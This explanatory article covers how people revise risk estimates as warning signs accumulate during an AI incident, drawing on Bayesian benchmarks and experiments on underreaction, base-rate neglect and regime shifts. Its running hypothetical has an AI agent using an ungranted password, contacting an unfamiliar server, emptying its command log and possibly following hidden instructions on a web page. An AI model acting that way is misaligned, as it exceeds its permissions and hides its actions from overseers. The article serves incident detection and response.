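# Why risk estimates lag behind accumulating warning signs during an AI incident

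## What counts as a lag, and how to measure it

Suppose an on-call engineer answers automated alerts outside office hours for a company that runs AI agents, which are programs that carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. At nine in the evening, an alert shows that an agent opened a file its task did not require. Most such alerts come to nothing, so the engineer makes a note and carries on. Half an hour later, the same agent tries a password nobody gave it. Then it contacts an unfamiliar server, and then the log that should hold its commands turns out to be empty. At each point the engineer has some idea, perhaps vague, of how likely it is that something serious is happening, and each alert may change it.

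A review held the next morning may well conclude that the risk estimate rose too slowly, but that conclusion requires a standard for how fast the estimate should have risen. Psychologists have studied how people revise probabilities since the 1960s, when Ward Edwards and his students started the field (Benjamin, 2018, *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*).

### The Bayesian benchmark

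A *warning sign* is an observation that is more likely if the incident is serious than if it is harmless. Its *likelihood ratio* is its probability in a serious incident divided by its probability in a harmless one. An alert that appears in 80% of serious incidents and 20% of harmless ones has a likelihood ratio of 4.

Bayes' rule, the theorem that fixes how evidence should change a probability, is easiest to use with odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 1% is odds of 1 to 99. In this form the rule is just multiplication:

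odds after the signs = odds before × ratio of sign 1 × ratio of sign 2 × …

The resulting estimate is the *Bayesian benchmark*. Suppose one in a hundred episodes that begin like the engineer's proves serious, and each alert has a likelihood ratio of 4 whatever the other alerts show. Four successive alerts raise the odds from 1/99 to 4/99, 16/99, 64/99 and 256/99, which correspond to probabilities of 3.9%, 13.9%, 39% and 72%.

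Counting cases gives the same answer. Among 10,000 such episodes, 100 are serious and 9,900 are harmless. The first alert appears in 80 of the serious episodes and 1,980 of the harmless ones, so 3.9% of the episodes with that alert are serious. All four alerts appear in about 41 serious episodes and 16 harmless ones, so 72% of the episodes with all four are serious.

Now let the engineer take each ratio as 2 instead of 4.

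| Warning signs seen | Benchmark | Engineer's estimate | Gap in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.9% | 2.0% | 2 |
| 2 | 13.9% | 3.9% | 10 |
| 3 | 39% | 7.5% | 32 |
| 4 | 72% | 13.9% | 58 |
| 5 | 91% | 24% | 67 |
| 6 | 98% | 39% | 58 |
| 7 | 99% | 56% | 43 |

The benchmark passes 10% at the second sign and the engineer at the fourth, two signs late. The benchmark passes 50% at the fourth sign and the engineer at the seventh, three signs late. The engineer treats a factor of 4 as a factor of 2, which halves each step on a logarithmic scale, so reaching any given threshold takes about twice as many signs. After one sign, the engineer's estimate is only two percentage points too low, and nobody would notice. The error is the same size at every step, but it affects the percentage most in the middle of the incident, when there may still be time to act.

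Revising in the right direction but by less than the benchmark is *underreaction*, which psychologists also call conservatism. Revising by more is *overreaction*. A person can give the evidence too little weight and still overreact, or give it too much and still underreact, because the starting probability also matters. Benjamin therefore separates underinference (giving a sign too little weight) from base-rate neglect (giving the starting probability too little weight). An engineer who ignores the 1% starting probability and begins from even odds reaches 67% after a single alert, even if she understates the alert's likelihood ratio as 2, while the benchmark is 3.9%.

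### Estimate lag, information lag and action lag

The gap in the table is *estimate lag*, the difference between a person's probability, stated or implied, and the benchmark for the signs that person has seen. *Information lag* is a delay that occurs because a sign never reached the person making the estimate. Suppose the third and fourth alerts went to another team's channel. The engineer has seen two signs and estimates a 13.9% probability, which matches the benchmark for two signs, but the benchmark for all four is 72%. This engineer has information lag and no estimate lag, so sending all the alerts to one place would help, but training in probability would not.

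The engineer might instead see all four signs, put the probability at 72%, and still wait an hour because the only person with authority to stop the agent is asleep. This is *action lag*, the delay between reaching an estimate high enough to justify action and acting on it. Better estimates would not shorten it. One remedy is an *escalation trigger*, a condition set in advance under which someone must call in others, pause an activity or stop it. Where to set the trigger depends on how damaging a delay would be compared with a *false alarm*, an escalation over something that turns out to be harmless.

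An estimate lag has different remedies again, such as writing down the likelihood ratios beforehand or having software do the multiplication.

The three are hard to tell apart from the outside because most incident records list actions, and few include probability estimates. An engineer who did nothing until midnight may have put the risk at 5% all evening, or may have put it at 60% and feared looking foolish. Anyone who infers the estimate from the action will mistake the fear for poor judgment. Asking people for a number during the incident solves this problem. Asking is also worthwhile during *near misses*, events that caused no incident but could foreseeably have done so, because the estimates haven't yet been influenced by a disaster.

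### Testing for lag without knowing the truth

Calculating the benchmark requires a likelihood ratio for every warning sign, and these ratios are usually unavailable outside the laboratory. Economists have found two tests that don't need them.

A lag can be detected by checking whether revisions to the risk estimate are predictable. If the engineer knows at ten o'clock that the incident will look more serious at eleven, they already have reason to think it more serious at ten. A rational person would have used that reason, as *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) explains, so the next change in a sound estimate must average zero given everything known so far. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, turned this idea into a test of whether each revision to a forecast of the same event is uncorrelated with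 earlier revisions, as it should be. Suppose the second alert should take the engineer from 3.9% to 13.9%, but the estimate goes to 9% at once and reaches 13.9% only an hour later, with no further news. One rise of about five points is followed by another, and over many episodes this pattern will appear as a correlation between successive revisions.

The test works well on someone who absorbs each piece of news gradually. It is much weaker on the engineer in the table, who discounts each sign and never makes up the difference later. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, point out that steady misweighting of this kind leaves little correlation between one revision and the next. They propose a test that compares movement with the reduction in uncertainty. *Movement* is the sum of the squared changes in a probability. *Uncertainty* is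 p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a sound estimator, movement must on average equal the uncertainty removed.

In their example, a person watches two fair coin flips and estimates the chance of two heads. The estimate starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the estimate drops to zero, a movement of 1/16. If it lands heads, the estimate rises to 50% and then goes to either 100% or zero, for a total movement of 5/16 in both cases. Tails and heads are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty, as it should.

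If the person instead goes only halfway after the first coin, to 37.5% on heads or 12.5% on tails, and learns the truth after the second, average movement falls to 2.5/16. Reaching certainty with too little movement is a sign of underreaction, while too much movement is a sign of overreaction and also of base-rate neglect.

If a person never looks at the first coin, their estimate stays at 25%, then jumps to 100% a quarter of the time and drops to zero otherwise. Average movement is again 3/16, a perfect score. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that people who miss a signal still pass, because their beliefs are sound for someone who received less information. So the movement test can reveal estimate lag but not information lag.

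It also needs a lot of data. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a single run of estimates can show too much movement but never too little, so this test cannot establish underreaction from one incident timeline. Their rule of thumb is to collect a total movement of at least 3. An episode that starts at 1% and runs to a known outcome contributes about 0.01 on average, so the engineer's company would need some 300 complete records, with perhaps three serious incidents among them. Where researchers have had enough data, the two tests have given results in different directions. Nordhaus found positively correlated revisions in fifty of fifty-one tests, while the estimates from Augenblick and Rabin's panel of geopolitical forecasters moved about 20% too much.

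### Why disasters mislead

Both tests hold on average over all episodes, including uneventful ones. Incident reviews mostly cover episodes that went wrong, and sound estimates look different in that sample.

The alert in the earlier example appears in 80% of serious cases and 20% of harmless ones. If the risk estimate starts at 1%, it rises to 3.9% if the alert appears at the next check. It falls to about 0.25% if the alert does not appear, because its absence is also evidence. The average estimate after one check is therefore 3.2% among serious cases and 0.98% among harmless ones. Weighted by the starting probabilities of 1% and 99%, these give an overall average of 1%, the same as the starting estimate.

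Over four checks, the average sound estimate among cases that prove serious runs 3.2%, 9.2%, 22%, 35%, so it is still well below 50% at the end. A reviewer who saw only these cases would see one rise after another and would probably conclude that the estimates lagged. They did not, because these estimates are the benchmark against which lag is measured.

Hart and Rinott (2020) prove in *Posterior Probabilities* that someone who knows the true state should expect evidence to raise another person's sound estimate of that state's probability, however the evidence arises, unless it is worthless. But the estimate can fall when the outcome of interest covers more than one state. In one of their examples, three states are equally likely and two of them count as the outcome, so its estimated probability starts at 66.7%. If the true state is the one of those two whose signals resemble those of the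 third state, the estimate falls on average to 65.7%. Similarly, an unusual serious incident that looks much like a harmless one can lower a sound estimate of the risk.

An estimate can also climb steadily without lagging if each rise is balanced by the chance of a large fall. Augenblick and Rabin describe a politician who wins an election only by avoiding any gaffe until polling day. With three days left and an even chance of a gaffe each day, the probability of winning is 12.5%. It rises to 25%, then 50%, then 100% if there is no gaffe, and drops to zero if there is one. The forum post *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* uses the same reasoning to defend people whose estimates drift upward for years, because frequent small rises can balance a small chance of a large fall. The engineer may be in this position while a colleague looks for a routine explanation. Each quarter of an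 hour without one makes the matter slightly more worrying, and finding one would end the worry at once.

Looking only at disasters also makes warning signs seem more reliable than they are. Ecologists ran into this problem when they searched the histories of collapsed lakes and reefs for early signals. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) shows that selecting systems because they collapsed can make signals appear to have preceded even chance collapses. In financial markets, *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions* found that a strong rise in price variability preceded every known crash it examined, but also found seven other strong rises that no crash followed. Those seven are like the 16 harmless episodes with all four alerts in the engineer's example. Without such cases, we can't estimate how often a sign appears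 when no harm follows, so we can't calculate a likelihood ratio.

The reviewer is another source of error. *Hindsight bias* is the tendency to judge an outcome as more foreseeable than it was, once it is known. *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* reports an experiment in which people weighed evidence about whether a city should take precautions against a flood, some as if at a hearing beforehand and others as if at a trial after the damage. According to Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023), 24% of the hearing group wanted the precaution, while 56.9% of the trial group said the city should have taken it.

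It is still unclear how general hindsight bias is. Baruch Fischhoff's founding experiment of 1975 has a poor replication record. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, ratings of foreseeability fell by 12.6 points once participants knew the outcome, but their memory of what they had expected still shifted toward it by 7.2 points. This memory shift is a problem for incident reviews, which tend to rely on people's recollection of what they thought at the time.

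Even modest hindsight can create a false estimate lag. If a reviewer who knows the outcome assigns each alert an inflated likelihood ratio of 10, the reviewer's benchmark after two alerts is 50%, and an engineer who correctly estimated 13.9% appears to lag by 36 points. Setting the ratios before the outcome is known and recording estimates at the time removes most of this problem.

### When slow revision is right

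Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio of each sign *given the signs already seen*. Four alerts that all stem from one misconfigured permission count as one sign, so the estimate should stop at 3.9%. Multiplying by 4 for each alert gives an unjustified 72%. If the four alerts carry as much information as two independent ones, the right answer is 13.9%, which is what the supposedly slow engineer believed. A commenter on the forum post about updating all the way describes a person who hears one acquaintance after another adopt a belief and counts each as fresh evidence, when all of them may have read the same thing. If they did, a person whose estimate has risen steadily should lower it.

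A sound estimate should rise even more slowly if the engineer doubts the ratios. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that the monitoring software is faulty, and that a faulty monitor raises each alert half the time whatever the agent does. The benchmark after each of the four alerts becomes 1.8%, 3.0%, 4.6% and 6.9%, because a string of alerts is now partly evidence of a broken monitor. A reviewer who assumed a ratio of 4 would wrongly conclude that an engineer at 6.9% was 65 points behind. On these assumptions, the engineer from the table, at 13.9%, has overreacted. Checking the monitor is probably the quickest way to improve the estimate.

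The right explanation may also be missing from the list. *Update more slowly!*, another forum post, imagines a woman who claims to be psychic and calls three coin flips correctly. Luck, a two-headed coin and real powers come to mind at once, but a few minutes' thought produces several more explanations, such as that she has learned to control the toss. The post's advice is to think before revising. A commenter objects that this is different from revising by less than the evidence warrants, which is an error however long one has thought. The same distinction applies during an incident, when taking five minutes to ask what else could produce the alerts may be worthwhile even though it delays the estimate.

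There is also a more surprising argument, that underreaction proper can beat Bayes' rule. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, study a person who moves only part of the way to the Bayesian answer, and a smaller part as observations accumulate:

new estimate = (1 − γ) × old estimate + γ × Bayesian estimate

Here γ is a weight between 0 and 1. In their example, a signal appears two thirds of the time in the true state and one third of the time in the other, but the person believes the figures are 10% and 90%, so they read the signal backwards. A Bayesian with this mistaken model becomes certain of the wrong state, while the cautious person settles at a probability of 7/24, about 29%, on the right one. If the person instead believes the figures are 90% and 10%, they read the signal the right way round but exaggerate its strength. The Bayesian then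 becomes certain of the true state, while the cautious person settles at 17/24, about 71%. Caution therefore brings the long-run estimate closer to the truth only when Bayes' rule would not have reached the truth.

These results are about endless streams of observations, whereas the engineer has only four alerts. They also depend on the form the caution takes. Bervoets and colleagues examine a rule that instead shrinks every likelihood ratio, as the engineer does by treating a ratio of 4 as 2. They find that it leads to the same final belief as Bayes' rule, even when the model is wrong.

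## Experiments in which the truth stays fixed

In a laboratory, the experimenter chooses the likelihood ratio of every sign, so anyone can calculate the benchmark. The standard design dates from the 1960s and uses bags of poker chips. Participants learn that one bag holds mostly red chips and the other mostly blue. The experimenter picks a bag at random, draws chips from it one at a time, putting each back before drawing the next, and asks how likely the bag is to be the mostly red one. The bag stays the same throughout. Applying this design to an incident means assuming that the agent either was doing something serious from the first alert onwards or never was.

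Benjamin quotes an example from Ward Edwards in which one urn is 70% red chips and the other is 70% blue. Twelve draws from one of the urns produce eight red chips and four blue ones. Edwards reported that most people's intuitive estimate of the probability that the chips came from the mostly red urn is roughly 70% or 80%, compared with a Bayesian benchmark of 97%.

Each red chip is 7/3 times as likely to come from the mostly red urn as from the other. Each blue chip is equally strong evidence for the other urn, so the four blue chips cancel four of the red ones and leave four red chips' worth of evidence. Four ratios of 7/3 multiply to about 30, and odds of 30 to 1 are a probability of 97%. Someone who answers 70% is stating odds of 7 to 3, which would be correct after a single red chip, so four chips have changed their estimate only as much as one should. An answer of 80% reflects about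 1.6 chips' worth of evidence. In *Conservatism in human information processing* (1982), Edwards offered a rule of thumb that fits both answers: people need two to five observations to change their minds as much as one observation should change them.

### Why people revise too little

Economists usually describe such answers with a formula that David Grether introduced in 1980:

stated odds = (starting odds)^d × (likelihood ratio of all the signs)^c

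Both exponents are 1 at the benchmark. A c below 1 means that someone gives too little weight to the signs, and a d below 1 means that they give too little weight to the starting odds, which is called base-rate neglect. The engineer who treated a ratio of 4 as if it were 2 had a c of 0.5. A person who answers 70% to Edwards's question has a c of 0.25.

The formula describes the error but doesn't explain why people make it. They might misjudge what each chip means, or understand each chip but combine the evidence badly. Edwards thought bad combining was probably the main cause, and later worked on computer programs that multiply a person's judgments of each piece of evidence. Such a program would help an engineer who knows that an unexplained password attempt has a ratio of 4 but cannot work out what four such attempts amount to. If the engineer mistakenly thought the ratio was 2, the program's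 answer would still be too low.

People who see only one chip have nothing to combine, so their answers help to separate these explanations. In the 16 single-draw problems that Benjamin collected, c averaged 0.70, and in the seven that paid participants for accuracy, it averaged 0.86. Some of the error therefore arises before people combine any draws, but it grows with the number of draws. Benjamin found nine papers that varied only the sample size, and in all nine, c was lower for larger samples.

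Reluctance to state a high number, even after reaching it privately, is unlikely to be the main cause of low estimates, given an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that Benjamin reviews. They described two decks of cards, one with two thirds of its cards marked *a* and the other with one third. Different groups heard that a sample contained 4 *a*'s and 2 *b*'s, or 8 and 4, or 40 and 20. The benchmark probabilities that the sample came from the first deck are 80%, 94% and 99.9999%, but the median answers were 68%, 70% and 70%. A reluctance to say 99% would not stop people at 70%, and in other experiments the median participant was willing to say 90%.

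Noise might also produce the pattern. A person who means to say 97% but makes a slip can miss by 97 points downwards and only 3 upwards, so careless answers lower the average even if nobody is biased. But such slips affect a median much less, and Kahneman and Tversky's figures are medians.

Those participants seem to have looked at the proportion of *a*'s, which was two thirds every time. With decks like these, the benchmark depends on the difference between the two counts, so two *a*'s out of two are exactly as informative as 51 out of 100, though hardly anyone feels that they are. In Benjamin's pooled data, people gave the sample proportion a weight of 0.85 and the sample size a weight of 0.41, whereas a sound estimator would give both a weight of 1. Someone watching a busy dashboard could make the same mistake, because a small surplus of worrying readings among hundreds looks like an even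 split.

Across 16 papers in which participants saw the whole sample at once and the two bags were equally likely, Benjamin estimates an average c of 0.20, or 0.38 when the experiment paid for accuracy. A person with a c of 0.38 treats a ratio of 4 as if it were 1.7. The engineer, with a c of 0.5, does better than average.

Training has had mixed results. In one experiment Benjamin describes, researchers told participants the correct answer after each of 60 problems, and the underreaction disappeared, mostly within the first ten problems. The same participants then overreacted to a new kind of problem that untrained people tend to get right, apparently because they had learned to give bigger numbers. In another experiment, 200 trials with feedback produced no detectable learning, except possibly at the start.

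### Base-rate neglect

Benjamin estimates that the other exponent, d, is also below 1, averaging 0.60 overall and 0.43 in experiments that paid participants for accuracy. When serious incidents are rare, a low d makes people too worried at the start, and a low c makes their worry grow too slowly.

Which error dominates depends on how often the person discounts old evidence. Benjamin distinguishes people who pool all the signs so far and revise from the original odds from people who treat their latest estimate as the new starting odds each time. The two methods give the same answer at the benchmark but not when d is below 1, because people who revise step by step discount the old evidence again with each revision.

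The table applies the averages from the paid experiments to alerts with a ratio of 4 and a starting probability of 1%.

| Warning signs seen | Benchmark | Person who pools the signs | Person who revises step by step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.9% | 19% | 19% |
| 2 | 13.9% | 28% | 48% |
| 3 | 39% | 40% | 62% |
| 4 | 72% | 53% | 68% |
| 5 | 91% | 66% | 70% |
| 6 | 98% | 77% | 71% |

Both people overreact at first and underreact from the fourth alert onwards, so whether they "lag" depends on when someone asks for their estimate. The step-by-step person's estimate never rises above about 72%, however many alerts arrive, because each new alert only makes up for the old evidence that has faded.

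These calculated figures extrapolate the averages far beyond the conditions tested. Grether's 1980 experiment, for example, used starting probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3, and the same exponent may not hold at 1%.

### Weak signs and strong signs

Benjamin says the general finding of underreaction may surprise readers, since most of us know people who jump to conclusions. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, attribute part of this conflict to the strength of the signs researchers chose to test. Among the experiments Benjamin surveyed that used one draw and two mirror-image bags, none tested a draw that pointed to the right bag less than 60% of the time.

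In one experiment, 500 people saw a single card from one of two equally likely decks and were asked which deck it came from. The decks held 337 or 1,665 cards, awkward numbers that discouraged people from reading the answer directly from the card counts. The card pointed to the right deck anywhere from 50.5% to 95.3% of the time, a figure called the signal's precision. Almost everyone revised their estimates in the right direction, but on average they revised too much when the precision was below 0.64 (a likelihood ratio of about 1.8) and too little when it was above. In a follow-up with another 500 people and starting probabilities of 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2, the switch from revising too much to revising too little came at 0.68, a ratio of about 2.1.

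They fit the answers with a curve in which strength means the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

On this curve, people overweight weak evidence, treating a ratio of 1.1 as 1.16, and underweight stronger evidence, treating a ratio of 4 as 3.1 and a ratio of 20 as 7.6. If the engineer's empty command log has a ratio of 20, it should raise a 1% risk to 17%, but a person on the curve would raise it only to 7%. Ten trivial alerts with a ratio of 1.1 each should raise the same 1% risk to 2.6%, but that person would raise it to about 4%, assuming the error repeats with each alert.

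The proposed explanation is that people can easily tell which way a sign points but have only a rough idea of how strong it is. Because they know their guess is rough, they shade it toward some middling strength, which is too high for weak signs and too low for strong ones. Augenblick and colleagues contrast this with a model by Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber, in which unsure people shade their answer toward their earlier estimate and so generally underreact. The data fit shading toward the middle better, at least where the direction is obvious. The distortion was larger early in the session and among people who gave more erratic answers or scored worse on a short reasoning test, which fits the idea that it comes from rough guesses.

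An experiment by Ba, Bohren and Imas confirmed many of these patterns. They propose that people first attend to only some features of the problem and then process those features imprecisely. Augenblick and colleagues regard this explanation as complementary to their own. The difference may matter a lot in practice, because better arithmetic would not help people notice a feature they had missed.

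Because the card-deck task resembles a mathematics exam, Augenblick and colleagues also tested 500 basketball fans. The fans started with the true chance of winning in a given game situation and revised it after each of four possessions. A calculator based on past games supplied the benchmark. A basket is weak evidence of who will win in the first quarter and strong evidence in the fourth. Fans gave first-quarter events about 1.6 times the weight they deserved and fourth-quarter events less than two thirds. They switched from overreacting to underreacting around the third quarter.

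They also studied bets made with real money, using more than five million transactions on about 260,000 sporting events from the betting exchange Betfair. Nobody knows the correct probability at each minute of a real match, so they used the test that compares movement with the uncertainty removed. In all five sports, prices moved too much early in the game and too little toward the end. Some 20 years of data on S&P 500 share index options showed a similar pattern. When the expiry date was months away, prices moved back and forth even though little of the news was informative about the outcome. In the last two weeks before expiry, movement equaled the uncertainty removed or fell short of it.

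The total movement across a whole option contract was too high, so anyone who tested only complete contracts would conclude that investors overreact and would miss the underreaction at the end. A company that tests its incident records as a whole could make the same mistake if its engineers overreact to the early alerts and then underreact to the decisive ones.

The market evidence is less direct than the card experiments. A price is not one person's belief, and base-rate neglect can also cause excess movement. Matches and options also end at a fixed time, so late news about them is strong. An AI incident has no fixed end, so its late signs may be no stronger than its early ones. The dependence on the strength of the evidence still applies to incidents.

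### Four signs in a row

In most of the experiments so far, participants give a single answer, whereas the engineer implicitly gives one after every alert. *The Structure of Sequential Updating* (Sarnoff, 2025) found that a run of alerts is not just a series of single revisions, each starting where the last one stopped.

Each participant drew four cards from a deck that was either mostly blue or mostly orange, and gave a probability after each card. Cards matched the deck's main color 60% of the time in one group, a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and 80% of the time in another, a ratio of 4. The screen hid the participant's earlier estimates but kept all the drawn cards in view, so forgetting the evidence could not explain the results. Afterwards, the same people did one-shot problems in which they received a starting probability, such as 70%, and said what their estimate would be after one blue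 card and after one orange card.

Sarnoff could then compare each person's answers in the two problems. Suppose someone had reached 70% after three cards and moved to 80% after a fourth card, which was blue. In the one-shot problem, the same person was given a starting probability of 70% and saw a blue card. If the current estimate sums up everything that matters about the past, the two answers should match, however poor the person's rule for updating is.

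After sequences that ended in a card agreeing with the majority, people's estimates were higher in the sequence than in the one-shot problem. With the weaker cards, the gap was 3.8 points after three cards and 6.9 points after four. With the stronger cards, the gaps were 4.1 and 13.6 points. In some cases the gap reached about 15 points, which Sarnoff compares to the effect of an additional card.

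"Higher" here means higher than the same person's one-shot answer, not higher than the benchmark. People who drew the weaker cards gave estimates close to the benchmark. After two cards for one deck and one for the other, their average estimate was 58% and the benchmark is 60%. After three for and one against, the average was 68.7% and the benchmark is 69%. These cards have a precision of 0.6, close to the point where Augenblick and colleagues found that errors change sign, so their results would predict a small error. People who drew the stronger cards clearly lagged at first. After one card, their average estimate was about 70%, while the benchmark is 80%.

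Sarnoff's participants made larger revisions, relative to their own one-shot answers, as the sequence went on. If they had discounted every sign by the same fraction, like the engineer who halves each step, they would have fallen further behind with each one. Single-sign experiments can therefore exaggerate how far behind someone will be after watching an incident from the beginning. However, the sequence had only four cards, and the study had just 47 usable participants in the group with weaker cards and 48 in the group with stronger ones.

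Participants seem to have judged the whole collection of cards afresh each time. Two blue cards are exactly as strong evidence as three blue and one orange. Yet among the majority who ignored the order of the cards, estimates in the group with weaker cards were 7.2 points higher for three blue and one orange. When the colours were evenly split, nearly everyone correctly went back to 50%. Sarnoff suggests that once the evidence favours one side, people take a larger total as extra support for it. Kahneman and Tversky's participants, who saw their samples all at once, tended instead to give higher estimates when a larger proportion of the sample favoured one side. People apparently use different shortcuts depending on how the evidence arrives.

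In another of Sarnoff's comparisons, some participants drew a first card and judged for themselves how likely it made one deck. Others never saw a first card and were told at the outset that the deck had an 80% chance, which is exactly what one of the stronger cards should imply. Those who were told the number started about ten points higher. Both groups then saw the same three further cards, two for the favoured deck and one against. When the last card favoured that deck, the people who had seen the first card finished about five points above those who had only been told the number. An engineer who takes over an incident with only a percentage may likewise respond less to the next alerts than the colleague who went home would have done, and passing on the list of signs as well takes little effort.

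### A reassuring sign after several worrying ones

In Sarnoff's experiment, most people gave about the same estimate whatever order the cards came in. But 14 of the 47 participants with weaker cards and 11 of the 48 with stronger ones overreacted when the latest card contradicted the run. Among the 14 with weaker cards, estimates were 38 points lower after three blue cards and then an orange one than after the same four cards with the orange one earlier. The right answer in either case is 69% for the blue deck. Many of these participants ended up below 50%, so a single contrary card had led them to favour the wrong deck.

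The effect was short-lived. When the orange card came third and another blue card followed, these people's estimates returned to within a few points of the benchmark. Kieren and co-authors had earlier compared different groups of people and found the same pattern, in which people overreacted to a sign that broke a streak, then returned roughly to their earlier estimates after the next sign. Sarnoff compared each person with themselves and found that only some people do this, and that the same people tend to do it repeatedly. The comparison also shows that the sequence matters, since the minority's estimates after the contrary card were 19 points higher in the matching one-shot problem.

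Now suppose the engineer has seen three alerts with a ratio of 4 each and puts the risk at 39%, as the benchmark requires. A colleague then reports that the unfamiliar server belongs to a supplier. If this finding is four times as likely in a harmless incident as in a serious one, it cancels one alert and the risk falls to 13.9%. That is still nearly fourteen times the starting figure and may well justify having someone keep investigating. If the experimental pattern carries over, between a quarter and a third of engineers would lower their estimates much further and might dismiss all of the evening's alerts.

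In the laboratory, the next card corrected this error. During an incident, the engineer may have closed the case or gone to bed by then, and if monitoring has stopped, the next sign could go unseen. A temporary error in the estimate can have permanent effects if someone makes a decision before it is corrected. The figure of a quarter to a third comes from small samples, but the precaution they suggest takes little effort. Before closing a case because of one reassuring finding, the engineer can review the earlier signs and check which of them it actually explains.

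### The question changes the answer

In the experiments above, participants judged a hidden state, such as which deck the cards came from. People on an incident call also ask what will happen next. Fan, Liang and Peng (2024), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, asked the same people both kinds of question about the same evidence and found opposite errors.

Their participants saw one month's share price growth for an imaginary firm. They knew that a good firm's growth varied around an average of 100 and a bad firm's around 0. One task was to estimate the probability that the firm was good, and the other was to estimate its expected growth next month. The correct answer to both is the same number. If the firm has a 70% chance of being good, its expected growth is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0, or 70. The instructions explained this formula, and participants had to pass a test on it before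 they could begin.

| | Probability that the firm is good | Forecast of next month's growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers that underreacted | 60.8% | 39.7% |
| Answers close to the benchmark | 15.2% | 6.4% |
| Answers that overreacted | 24.1% | 53.9% |
| Average revision (benchmark 23.3) | 14.3 | 32.7 |

The forecast takes an extra step, but this added difficulty doesn't explain the gap. Fan and colleagues showed some participants their own answer to the first question while they made the forecast, which left only the easy step to do, and the gap hardly changed. A mistaken belief that good months follow good months doesn't explain it either. In another version, participants forecast a different variable that was exactly 100 for a good firm and 0 for a bad one, so it depended only on the firm's type. The average revisions were 13.4 for the state and 34.1 for the forecast, against a benchmark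 of 23.1.

People seem to take a different shortcut for each question. When participants judged the firm, their most common response, at 30% of answers, was to leave the starting probability unchanged. When they forecast growth, 20% of answers were exactly 100 after good news or exactly 0 after bad news, as if one month's news were conclusive. Another 12% repeated the growth figure the participant had just seen. These shortcuts became less common when the researchers asked participants to estimate growth in the previous month instead of the next one, so thinking about the future appears to be part of the cause.

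An engineer might therefore call an incident "probably nothing" and, a minute later, expect the agent to try another password because it has just tried one. These judgments are inconsistent if only a compromised agent would keep trying passwords. A team can catch the inconsistency by asking both how likely it is that the agent is compromised and what it will do next, although comparing the answers won't by itself show which one is wrong.

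The evidence that people revise forecasts more than estimates of the current state is stronger than the evidence that their forecasts overreact. In a version of the experiment where the news was only "up" or "down", Fan and colleagues found average revisions, on a comparable scale, of 11.0 for the state and 14.2 for the forecast, both below the benchmark of 18.7. In the main experiment, forecasts also no longer overreacted on average once the researchers excluded answers outside the range from 0 to 100 and revisions in the wrong direction. An alert that either fires or stays silent resembles the up-or-down news, so asking people what comes next may bring them closer to the benchmark without taking them past it.

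## Experiments in which the situation changes

The decks and bags in those experiments stayed the same once the drawing began, but incidents often start with a change. The engineer's agent may have worked safely for weeks, then gone wrong as soon as it received a new permission or read a web page with hidden instructions. Reassuring evidence from before the change is then out of date. If last week's logs contained no warning signs, they are evidence that the agent is safe tonight only to the extent that nothing has changed since.

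The Bayesian benchmark can allow for this. Let q be the chance that a safe system turns dangerous between one check and the next, and suppose that a dangerous system stays dangerous. Each check then involves two steps:

odds just before the check = (odds after the last check + q) / (1 − q)

odds after the check = odds just before the check × likelihood ratio of what the check finds

Suppose ten checks find nothing and each of the next four raises an alert. Each alert again has a ratio of 4, and each quiet check has a ratio of 1/4. If the agent's state is fixed and the risk starts at 1%, the ten quiet checks outweigh the four alerts, and the benchmark ends at about 1 in 400,000.

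If q is 1%, quiet checks cannot lower the estimate below about 0.3%, because the agent may have turned since the last check. The four alerts in the same record then raise it to 5%, 21%, 52% and 82%. If q is 0.1%, the final estimate is 30%. An engineer who thinks "it has been fine for weeks" and ignores the alerts is treating the state as fixed. But the correct estimate also depends heavily on q, which people on an incident call rarely know.

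### Detecting a change of regime

Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, tested how well people handle this kind of problem when they do know q. Forty people at the University of Chicago watched a computer draw ten balls per round, one at a time, starting from a bin of mostly red balls. Before each draw the computer might switch to a bin of mostly blue balls, and once it switched, it stayed there. After every ball, participants estimated the probability that it had come from the blue bin. They earned more for accurate estimates, and at the end of each round they learned whether and when the switch had happened.

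The chance of a switch before each draw was 2%, 5%, 10% or 20%. The main color made up 60%, 75% or 90% of each bin, so a blue ball had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, 3 or 9. Both percentages stayed on the screen throughout the round. Massey and Wu judged each revision by applying Bayes' rule to the participant's own previous estimate, so an early mistake did not count again with every later ball.

After a blue ball, the typical estimate rose by 8.4 percentage points but should have risen by 15.8. After a red ball, it hardly moved but should have fallen by 2.8 points. So people underreacted to reassurance as well as warnings.

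Massey and Wu then worked out which values of the two numbers best explained the answers. Their results imply that participants behaved roughly as if the screen had shown the figures on the right.

| Number on the screen | True value | Value that fits the answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a switch | 2% | 3.4% |
| | 5% | 5.8% |
| | 10% | 7.1% |
| | 20% | 10% |
| Likelihood ratio of a blue ball | 1.5 | 2.1 |
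| | 3 | 2.8 |
| | 9 | 5.6 |

People responded to both numbers, but not nearly enough. They treated a tenfold range in the chance of a switch as if it were threefold. Massey and Wu call this *system neglect*, which means attending more to the latest signals, which are in the foreground, than to the background process that produces them.

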